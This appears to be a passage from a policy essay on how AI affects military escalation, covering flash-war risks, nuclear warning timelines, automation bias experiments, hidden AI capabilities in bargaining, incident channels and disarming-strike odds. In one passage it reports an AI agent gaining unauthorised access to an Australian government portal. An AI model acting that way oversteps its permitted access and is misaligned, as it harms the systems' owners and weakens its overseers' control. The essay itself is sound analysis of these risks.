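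*The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko and others based on the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 flash crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. A firm had decided to make a very large sale in a nervous market, and fast trading made the fall steeper. *Preventing a flash war*, an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, calls high-frequency algorithms the main drivers of the crash, which appears to overstate their role. If the analogy between the crash and war holds, automated weapons are more likely to worsen an incident during a period of tension than to start a war in peaceful times.

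In some ways a flash war would be harder to stop or undo than a flash crash. The Chicago exchange could pause trading for everyone, but no authority can make both armies pause. Exchanges could also undo some of the damage by cancelling clearly erroneous trades, which they did in 286 securities, according to testimony from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

In other ways war gives people more time than trading does. Physical fighting depends on logistics, as Rodriguez notes in a summary of the Scharre interview, whereas cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A boat that has fired all its missiles has to return to port, while a trading program can keep selling. Stopping can also make a market crash worse, as it did when prices began to move strangely and many trading firms' computers withdrew, leaving fewer buyers. A weapon that stopped firing when it met something unexpected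 would usually calm the fighting, although its commander might fear what the rival would do during the pause.

The biggest difference is that a market crash is over once prices have fallen, while a skirmish between machines becomes a war only if leaders continue it. They may show less restraint than they did after single incidents, because a leader who loses 20 aircraft in a minute has good reason to think the rival has attacked. Accidental or inadvertent escalation could therefore lead to deliberate escalation.

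There is little direct evidence about how often this might happen. Scharre says that armed forces have seldom used automated air and missile defences in automatic mode in a conflict, though such systems have existed since at least the 1980s. In 2003 the American Patriot system shot down friendly aircraft.

### Small error rates and many decisions

Speed also increases the number of decisions that machines make, and so the number of chances for a serious mistake. Suppose automated systems on both sides make 10,000 decisions a day during a crisis, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is

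1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10 per cent. Over a crisis of 13 days it would be about 73 per cent.

A machine can be ten times as reliable as a person on each decision and still be no safer overall if it makes ten times as many decisions. A human crew that made 1,000 decisions a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each, would have the same daily risk of error as a machine that made 10,000 decisions a day with a 1 in 100,000 chance of error in each.

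Human review would help if people had time for it. If they caught nine errors out of ten, the chance of an uncaught error would fall to about 1 per cent a day, or 12 per cent over the 13 days. But a "serious error" here might only be a shot at the wrong drone, and most such errors would not lead to war. The errors would also not be independent, because thousands of systems may run the same software. A shared flaw might cause no trouble for months and then make many of them fail on the same day. A rival would then find it hardest to believe that the attack was a mistake.

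### Pausing a machine war

*Preventing a flash war* proposes a military version of the trading pause. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. A treaty would require every autonomous weapon and decision-support system to scale back its attacks when the measure rose too fast. Surveillance would continue so commanders could see what was happening.

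The article acknowledges that an aggressor might take what it wanted without triggering the pause, but argues that the measure could cover subtler kinds of aggression and that a local defeat may be better than a wider war. The pause also raises a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. Each side would gain by keeping its own weapons active while its rival's were paused, and neither could easily inspect the other's software during a battle.

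Governments have not agreed even on simpler rules. About 100 countries have supported regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this at United Nations talks in November 2026. Participants promised to discuss possible rules for up to two more years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

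Each government can still limit what its own machines may do in a crisis. Scharre points out that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will understand roughly what that means. He doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences the same way. When Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962, Kennedy could set aside the agreed response because people still had to carry it out.

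### A missile warning, minute by minute

Under launch on warning, a leader has to decide before the attacking missiles land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but steps other than the leader's decision take up most of that time. The breakdown below uses round, illustrative figures. Public accounts of American procedure broadly agree on the order of the steps, but not on how long each takes.

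| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rockets' hot exhaust | 1 | 1 |
| Warning staff check the data | 3 | 4 |
| Officers hold a conference and reach the leader | 4 | 8 |
| Advisers explain the attack and the options | 2 | 10 |
| The leader decides | 12 | 22 |
| Staff confirm and send the order | 2 | 24 |
| Missile crews check the order and fire | 3 | 27 |
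| The missiles get clear of the area | 3 | 30 |

Everything except the leader's decision takes 18 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might land in 15, so unless the staff skipped checks, the leader would lose the option of firing before it landed. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have only six minutes to decide.

The deadline for deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons comes from the policy of launching on warning. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders might have days or weeks in other situations. A leader with missile submarines safely at sea can wait until minute 31, when incoming missiles would already have landed, and find out whether anything has exploded.

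### Whether glide weapons cut the window to single digits

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI has already shortened the time leaders have to decide through boost-glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. A rocket lifts and releases the weapon, which then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, steering as it goes. The article says these weapons cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10.

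The article's claim depends on these weapons being detected late, which in turn depends on the sensor. The claim cannot rest on speed, because even by the article's account the weapons fly little faster than intercontinental ballistic missiles.

Ground radar detects a glider late because the curve of the Earth hides low, distant objects. A ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometres up comes into a radar's line of sight about 3,400 kilometres away, while a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres stays hidden until it is about 800 kilometres away. At roughly 5.5 kilometres a second, the radar would detect the warhead about ten minutes before it arrived overhead and the glider two to three minutes before. Targets far behind the radar would have a few more minutes of warning.

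Satellites, by contrast, detect the rocket that launches the glider, and its exhaust is as hot as any other large missile's. They would report the launch within about a minute, so the leader would still have 12 minutes. Computer modelling by Cameron Tracy and David Wright also suggests that existing infrared satellites could detect the glider itself for most of its flight, because air friction heats it. They found that a ballistic missile on a low, flat path would reach a distant target sooner than a glider.

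The claim of single-digit minutes is therefore wrong for an attack on the United States, unless something blinds its satellites. It is more plausible for a state that relies on radar, but many such states already have very little time. Ordinary ballistic missiles can fly from India to Pakistan in under ten minutes. The article also overstates how long leaders had to think before glide weapons existed, because its starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes is close to a ballistic missile's whole flight time.

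Glide weapons may still make a false alarm more dangerous by making it harder to check. Radar can normally confirm a ballistic attack about halfway through its flight, while the leader is still deciding, but it could not confirm a glider attack until after minute 22, the deadline for the launch order. In the earlier example of an alarm during a crisis, a second sensor that detected nothing cut the chance of attack from 91 to 9 per cent. An empty radar screen would not lower that chance if a real glider attack would also leave the screen empty. A second, independent satellite system could provide that check instead.

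AI has contributed less to these weapons than the article implies. The article says AI-enabled controls and navigation made them possible, but the United States tested an unarmed hypersonic glide vehicle in 2010 and 2011, before the recent advances in machine learning. Better software may still improve how the weapons steer.

Any weapon that shortens useful warning increases the risk of both accidental and deliberate escalation. A leader with less time is more likely to act on a false alarm. A leader who fears losing missiles without warning also has more reason to strike first in a crisis, even if no alarm has sounded.

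### What happens to the minutes saved

Faster analysis could give leaders more time. Messmer (2025) argues in the Chatham House article *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early-warning systems could recognise patterns faster than people and analyse the data more fully, giving leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. Scharre sees a legitimate case for the same use, particularly under a launch-on-warning policy. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that people under time pressure rely on quick intuition, so extra minutes could also improve their decisions.

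In the budget above, AI could help most with checking the data and preparing the briefing, which together take five minutes. If it saved three of those minutes, the leader would have 15 minutes instead of 12. It could do little to shorten the time needed to find the leader or the missiles' flight time.

Those minutes help only if the analysis is right. Messmer warns that an AI system might report an attack that isn't happening, as the Soviet satellites did in 1983, and that people may be unable to tell how a neural network reached its conclusion. Horowitz warns that officers may also distrust a reliable system because of its early failures, and so ignore it when it correctly identifies a false warning.

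Whether leaders keep the time saved depends on what sets their deadline. Let r be the time until the rival's next move takes effect, and a the time a leader's own staff need for analysis and planning. The time left for thinking is

r − a

Physics fixes a missile's flight time, so every minute that a leader's staff save goes to the leader. In a conventional crisis, the time available depends partly on how fast the rival's staff work. Suppose B can make its next move in 24 hours and A's staff need 10 hours for their work, which leaves A's leader 14 hours to think. If AI doubles the speed of both staffs, B can move in 12 hours and A's staff need 5, which leaves the leader only 7.

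Doctrine may also leave leaders less time. Shanahan reports that General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". A command that measures success by how quickly it responds will tend to ask for an earlier decision. Horowitz thinks that fear of losing a fast conventional war could push a nuclear-armed state to adopt launch on warning, or to let commanders fire without a further order. But he notes that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional defeat, so faster defeat may not change their plans much.

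Slow staff work has sometimes given leaders time to change their minds, as Kennedy did about bombing the missiles in Cuba. *AI Frontiers* cites that crisis as one in which leaders had time to discard dangerous early proposals. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, list decision times measured in hours among the conditions that kept Cold War proxy conflicts from becoming wars between the great powers.

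If software had given Kennedy a detailed strike plan on the first afternoon of the Cuban crisis, he might have used it before anyone had worked out an alternative. The software might also have shown him sooner that the strike would miss some of the missiles. Staff could use the same tools to prepare a blockade or a diplomatic offer, but armed forces have more reason to buy them for planning attacks. Faster analysis should therefore reduce accidental escalation in nuclear early warning, provided it is accurate and leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning. In conventional crises it is more likely to increase deliberate escalation, because it gives leaders an attack plan sooner.

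### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The 2026 war shows how fast AI-supported forces can now attack. According to *AI Frontiers*, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Israel struck thousands more. American forces alone averaged about 360 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Both countries used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects, including their own forces, and to divide the targets among their units.

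Iran used AI to track targets including tankers and American helicopters. Its crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before circling American drones could find and destroy them. Each side then had to work out whether it had hit its target. This cycle repeated for months, and one military analysis called it a "90-second war".

We can learn little from these figures about how long people spent on each target, or how many strikes the forces could have made without AI. Messmer cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, had a high error rate and that its operators lacked time to check its recommendations. A person can be in charge of every strike and still do little more than approve what the system recommends.

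A brief opportunity to strike Iran's leaders hurried Trump's decision to start the war. AI played no known part in that decision, and fast targeting did not end the war as quickly as he promised. But software that finds more of these brief opportunities could put more leaders under pressure to act within days.

The same tempo would be more dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons. If only one target in 1,000 were connected to the country's nuclear forces, 10,000 strikes would hit ten such targets. The attacker might not realise this, and the defender might conclude that a disarming attack had begun. This is the form of inadvertent escalation Posen described, but the faster tempo leaves less time to notice the pattern and stop it.

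### The promise to keep humans in control

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is not legally binding. According to *AI Frontiers*, section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

Leaders gave up little by making this promise. *AI Frontiers* argues that neither Biden nor Xi would ever have considered handing the decision to a machine, because political leaders trust their own judgement and do not want to lose control. Horowitz likewise thinks armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of such weapons, though he treats Russia as a possible exception. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation. By most accounts, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack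 and got no response from the General Staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

Horowitz expects automation to tempt states that doubt they could retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Neither country is party to the Biden–Xi statement.

Other governments have since supported the principle, but this has had little effect on the states that would have to apply it. The UN General Assembly passed a Mexican-led resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026). In October 2026, an Indian delegate told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty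 banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, at a conference that all nine of those states had boycotted, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

If governments keep the promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans, they remove the risk that a faulty program will launch the weapons by itself. But the promise does not give leaders more time to decide. A leader could still approve a launch after two minutes because a machine misread its sensor data and recommended one.

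Shanahan, a retired American general, thinks the statement draws attention away from AI's influence on what leaders believe is happening. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they told the UN that they would keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That would cover analyzing a warning as well as launching a weapon. The United States proposed similar wording for a later international declaration on military AI, but the final version left it out. Shanahan also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, in assessments that support nuclear options. A leader could then at least ask which parts of a briefing a person had checked.

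Governments could give leaders more time by dropping plans to launch on warning. India favours taking nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert, and since 1998 it has sponsored a UN resolution on the danger of keeping them there. A government will be reluctant to take its weapons off alert if it doubts that they would survive an attack, and Horowitz expects the same doubt to make governments take more risks with AI.

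## How opaque AI systems change what rivals believe about each other

A leader in a crisis has to judge how likely the rival is to attack, how a war would go, and whether a dangerous incident was an accident. AI can make all three judgments harder. Officers often cannot see why a system reached its conclusion, governments cannot count each other's software the way they count missiles, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone ordered what a machine did.

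### Advice that officers cannot check

A technician can read the rules in an older warning program. Most recent AI instead uses neural networks, which turn data into answers through millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can find the reason for an answer by reading those numbers. An officer may see that the system estimates an 80 per cent chance of attack without knowing whether the estimate is based on troop movements or a quirk in its training data.

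Suppose B's analysts see a 10 per cent chance that A's naval exercise is cover for an attack, and their AI system then flags the exercise as an attack. In tests, the system flagged 90 per cent of simulated attacks and 10 per cent of harmless exercises, so the chance of attack rises to 50 per cent. But this exercise includes a new type of ship, and the system flags 30 per cent of harmless exercises that include one, so the chance is only 25 per cent. A leader whose F/S threshold is 40 per cent would attack at 50 per cent but wait at 25. Officers who could see that the system was reacting to the ship would know to correct for it.

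Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, makes that correction less likely. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

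People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The figure rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who got every practice round right changed their answer 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent among those who got none right.

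These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, including when they dropped a bad answer for a good one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who listens to AI than about how many mistakes listening causes.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. As a share of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets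 and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust of AI was much more common than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the study's total is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

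The cadets may have done better because of their training, as the researchers suggest, but other explanations are possible. The public took the test in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Neither group faced a decision about war, and the experiment could not show whether people miss a threat when the machine gives no warning, which may be the more dangerous mistake in early warning.

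People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Training individuals will not help if their orders are to trust the machine. For example, earlier reports said that Israeli operators lacked time to check targets from the Lavender system, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Staff cuts could have a similar effect, because they leave far fewer people to notice when something looks wrong. Before 2026, an American unit using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in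 the Iraq war.

Systems that write fluent prose may make the problem worse. Erskine and Miller argue that people mistake these systems, which predict likely next words, for something that reasons and seeks the truth. A leader who thinks a machine has weighed the moral case for war may defer to it more readily and feel less responsible for the result. Asking the system to explain itself may not help. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that push users to check the output themselves work better.

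### When trust and performance diverge

Whether officers trust a system too much or too little may depend on how long they have had it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three periods in how people come to trust a technology. In the first, users expect more than the technology can deliver and suffer from automation bias. Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. With enough experience, users reach "calibration", and their expectations match what the technology can do.

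His example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals kept their soldiers on familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready. He thinks the first period is the most dangerous for early warning, when armed forces might rely too heavily on an unreliable system to detect attacks, or take risks in a crisis because they overestimate what their surveillance can detect.

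Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when AI improves at a moderate pace, because a system may then impress people enough to be deployed while it still has serious flaws. If AI improves slowly, armed forces will see that it is not ready and not use it, while faster progress may make the systems they deploy reliable. He also thinks a small trust gap can be useful, because an officer who slightly distrusts a good missile-warning system is more likely to check its warnings.

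This account is plausible, but it only sketches how technologies tend to develop and has not yet been tested against nuclear systems. Horowitz himself notes that some technologies never go through a period of hype. There is also reason to doubt that trust in military AI will become well calibrated. Generals could learn what a rifle did because it stayed the same for years, but developers may replace or retrain an AI model every few months, leaving officers with experience of a system they no longer use. Nuclear crises are also so rare that officers may never have seen how any version behaves in one.

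Rivals can also differ in how much they trust their own warning systems at a given time. If A's officers trust theirs and B's officers don't, each government may misjudge how the other will respond to the same radar signal. B might assume that A's staff will discount an odd reading, as B's own staff would, when A's staff are about to brief their leader on an attack.

### Strength that a rival cannot count

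Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors have counted missiles under arms control treaties. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, outsiders can likewise estimate a data centre's capacity, but they find it far harder to tell which algorithms run inside. Spies may be able to find out for as long as they keep their access. Outsiders will know even less if developers stop releasing their best models and use them only internally.

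A government that wants a better settlement has a reason to show its rival how strong it is. It loses little by revealing its missiles, because they work just as well after the rival has counted them. But software that finds gaps in an air-defence network may stop working once the rival sees what it does and closes those gaps.

Suppose A and B both claim an island, and war would cost each side 0.15 of the island's value. B thinks each side has an even chance of winning, so it will let A have at most 0.65. But A has secret software that raises its chance to 0.85, which makes war worth 0.70 to A after costs, so no division satisfies both. If B knew A's real chance of winning, it would concede far more, making a deal possible. But if A proves its strength by showing B the software, B fixes its defences and the chances return to even. A could then get at most 0.65 by bargaining, which is less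 than the 0.70 it expects from a surprise attack. A therefore keeps the software secret and attacks.

This is a version of Fearon's private information problem that does not depend on bluffing. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2018) argues that both strong and weak states may hide the truth because an uninformed enemy may choose the wrong military strategy. War becomes more likely when the advantage of fighting an uninformed enemy outweighs the concessions that honesty would bring. The argument fits software well because much of its value can depend on surprise.

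Hidden information can spoil a bargain even when nobody plans a surprise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the problem to a sale in which buyer and seller each hide what the goods are worth to them. Economists have shown that no procedure can guarantee they will make every sale that would benefit both. A state that holds out for more of a disputed island sometimes ends up at war, just as a seller who holds out for a better price sometimes loses the customer.

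A may also be wrong about its own strength, since its figure of 0.85 might be a guess by the software's developers. If both governments admitted that they did not know who would win, they could still bargain as if each had an even chance. The danger comes when each instead assumes that its own chances are better than even, as a government in Horowitz's period of enthusiasm is especially likely to do.

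Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, but an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping a treaty may also expose its military secrets, and the state may then prefer an arms race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about the race to build AI far more capable than people, summarises this argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who identify the problem as a main reason arms control fails. The paper is pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, because the same systems have civilian and military uses, but more hopeful about a ban on building the most powerful systems. States could keep the computers that train such systems apart from those that run military software, and inspectors would see only the training computers. That might work for a ban, but B would learn nothing about what A's existing military software can do.

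B also has to guess at A's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a situation in which A is about to gain a lead in AI large enough to let it override B's sovereignty. A knows whether it would do this, but B does not, and B may start a war rather than take that risk. If A is peaceful, it wants to prove its restraint, but a promise is not enough because an aggressive government would make the same one.

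### Whether uncertainty makes leaders careful

Leaders who do not know what a rival's AI can do may decide not to provoke that rival. In 2023 the think tank CSIS ran two exercises to test how such ignorance affects a crisis, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the scenario, in which the players led an invented nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. Two groups of players received the same briefing, except that one was given an estimate of the rival's AI capability and the other was told only that it was unknown. Each player then chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures.

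The two groups' choices in the first round did not differ significantly, and in both groups more than 60 per cent of players combined several kinds of measure. Players who did not know the rival's capability tried harder to talk to it. They also wanted more surveillance to find out whether the rival was using AI that might misread them, although some feared that the surveillance would look like preparation for an attack.

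An exercise with 29 players would detect only a large difference, so the result is weak evidence that ignorance is harmless. The preference for talking somewhat supports the idea that ignorance makes leaders careful. But CSIS also concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once the two sides are fighting. Commanders then have a reason to attack the sensors and networks that feed those algorithms, and some of those networks may also serve the rival's nuclear forces.

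Caution also fails to solve the bargaining problem. Uncertainty restrains a government only if the government knows it is uncertain, and B, which believes the chances are even, doesn't know it has any reason to be cautious.

### Accident or order

Suppose one of state A's armed drones sinks a patrol boat belonging to state B, and A says the software failed. B has to decide whether to believe it. If B treats a real malfunction as an attack, it may retaliate against a government that meant no harm. If B accepts a false excuse, A goes unpunished and may attack again.

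B's answer should depend on how common malfunctions and ordered attacks are. Suppose that in a calm month the chance of a malfunction like this is 1 in 100 and the chance that A would order such an attack is 1 in 1,000. The sinking is then 91 per cent likely to be an accident. In a crisis, the chance of a malfunction might double to 2 in 100, while the chance of an ordered attack rises to 1 in 10. The sinking would then be 83 per cent likely to be deliberate.

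An apology barely changes B's estimate, because A would apologise whether or not the attack was deliberate. B learns more from acts that a guilty government would usually avoid. Suppose a government whose drone had failed would ground its whole drone fleet nine times out of ten, while one that had ordered the attack would do so only two times out of ten, because it wants to keep attacking. If A grounds its fleet, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls from 83 to 53 per cent. That is still high, but it gives B a reason to wait for more evidence.

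More use of AI makes it harder to tell accidents from deliberate attacks. If autonomous weapons often malfunction, a government that attacks to test its rival can more believably blame a malfunction. The rival could retaliate every time, which would deter attacks disguised as accidents but turn real accidents into battles. A better rule might be to demand compensation and a halt to flights whatever the cause, and to keep military retaliation for a repeated offence, though governments would have to accept that some deliberate attacks will go unpunished.

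A third party can also mislead a state about its rival's intentions. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, gives the example of hackers who break into a state's nuclear command system while posing as its rival. The victim may mistake the intrusion for the start of a first strike. An intrusion by the rival itself is also ambiguous, because spying on a command system can look like preparing to disable it.

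AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, raise the same question in peacetime. In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI gained access to an Australian government portal. Australia is a close American ally, so it had little reason to suspect an attack ordered by Washington. If a Chinese company's agent had gained the same access during a crisis over Taiwan, the incident would have been much harder to dismiss, even if the technical evidence were identical. A calm response to the OpenAI case would therefore be weak evidence of how a government would respond to a rival.

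### False images and reports

Leaders also form beliefs from pictures and news reports, which AI makes easy to fake. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. An altered video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian news outlets treated it as real. Indian television channels also falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in parliament by quoting a fake front page of a British newspaper.

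Nobody has shown that any of these falsehoods changed a military decision. Both governments had radar, pilots and intelligence officers to tell them what had been hit, and the Karachi story needed no AI. But Dar's mistake shows that a fake can reach a senior minister without his staff catching it. If voters believe a false report of a humiliating loss, it can also be harder for a leader to stop fighting, even if the leader knows the report is false.

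Fakes also make true evidence less convincing. A government trying to prove that its drone malfunctioned might release control-room video or the drone's records. If such material is easy to forge, the rival can reasonably ignore it, and the government loses one of the few ways to correct the first mistake in the drone example.

### Software with different ideas of deterrence

Two governments can have the same accurate facts and still interpret them differently. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence, and that AI could amplify the difference. Western theory mostly treats deterrence as a threat that keeps a rival from attacking. Russian doctrine describes "strategic deterrence" as a continuous activity, in peace and war, that combines military and other measures to shape a rival's behavior. The Russian approach relies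 more on coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation.

Russia might raise its nuclear alert level to apply pressure, much like the brinkmanship Schelling described. A Western system could report this as preparation for an attack if its designers assumed that states raise their alert level only when they expect to fight. A Russian system might classify Western restraint as a pause before an attack. Both systems could make these mistakes while working as designed. Even if the two governments used similar tools, or the same one, they could draw opposite conclusions, because the tool's assumptions would suit only one of them.

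Zatsepina bases this on doctrine and official statements, and makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces. Human analysts have also misread Russian signals for decades, and software might do better than they have if its designers trained it on how Russia has behaved in past crises. Several players in the CSIS exercise expected a system trained on past data to be slow to predict war because wars are rare. Such a system would be less likely to mistake pressure for an attack, but also less likely to recognise a real attack.

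An AI system's assumptions may be harder to challenge than a human analyst's. Two analysts who disagree about a Russian alert can argue about what each is assuming, but the assumptions inside a neural network are hard to find. A leader who sees only the network's conclusion may not realise that it depends on a theory of deterrence.

### A channel for AI incidents

The drone example suggests that the two governments would benefit from a quick way to explain an incident and a reason to believe the explanation. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

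In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. The new agreement would give governments a forum to share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. If a state already knew how a rival's drones normally behave, it could better judge whether one had gone wrong.

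A telephone line offers less, because a guilty government can use it as easily as an innocent one. A call helps only if it brings details that the other side can check or comes with a sacrifice, such as grounding the drones. Speed also matters, and India took two days to explain its stray missile in 2022. The other side must also take the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

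The new channel is too recent to judge by its results. It also has a gap, because a government cannot explain what a company's agent has done, as in the Australian case, until the company notices and reports it. A channel between Washington and Beijing can therefore work no faster than companies report to their own governments.

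## Whether AI makes a disarming or preventive strike more tempting

A channel for explaining accidents cannot stop a leader who means to attack. AI could give leaders new reasons to attack by making a rival's nuclear weapons look easy to destroy or the rival's AI programme look too dangerous to leave alone.

### What a disarming strike requires

A disarming strike destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. The attacker has to find the weapons, hit nearly all of them at about the same time, and stop any surviving weapons from reaching their targets.

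Missile silos don't move, so the hardest targets to track are submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. AI could combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and predict where a truck will go next. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how very advanced AI might detect a submarine from its wake or from small changes in water temperature. It adds that Chinese analysts have discussed using swarms of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow passages.

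An attacker that has found a mobile launcher may still miss it. During a missile's half-hour flight, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres. On open ground, it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. AI could help by planning the attack faster and by updating the missile's target in flight. The attacker also has to time the strikes closely, because the rival can fire its remaining missiles between the first explosion and the last.

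Missile defences would have to stop whatever survived and took off. AI might help them tell real warheads from decoys.

Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
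| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attack that is 95 per cent effective sounds nearly perfect, but it would almost certainly leave the rival able to destroy several cities.

A weakness at any step limits the whole attack. An attacker that tracks 97 per cent of an arsenal of 100 weapons and destroys 98 per cent of those it tracks will destroy about 95 on average. Perfect tracking would raise that only to 98, leaving two. A missile defence that stopped four out of five surviving weapons would cut the average number that land from five to one.

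Better tracking makes the most difference against a small arsenal. If the rival has 20 weapons, raising the chance of destroying each from 95 to 99 per cent raises the chance of destroying them all from 36 to 82 per cent. This matters in Korea, where, according to Modern War Institute, the South already has a strategy of using conventional weapons against the North's nuclear forces, and AI could improve the South's targeting. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

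### Why such figures are unsafe to act on

The table assumes that each failure is independent, which is unrealistic. If 20 of the 100 weapons are on one submarine and the attacker loses track of it, all 20 survive. Flawed tracking software could mistake decoys for launchers across the whole country.

Linked failures change the risks of a strike even when the average number of surviving weapons stays the same. If an attack on 100 weapons has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, and failures are independent, the attacker can expect about five to survive, with only about a 1 per cent chance that more than ten do. If all the failures instead come from one hidden flaw, the attack destroys all 100 weapons 95 per cent of the time and none the other 5 per cent. The average is still five, so a briefing that gave only the average would not distinguish the two cases. But a frightened leader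 might find a 95 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, with a 5 per cent chance of facing the entire arsenal, more tempting than near-certain retaliation by a few weapons.

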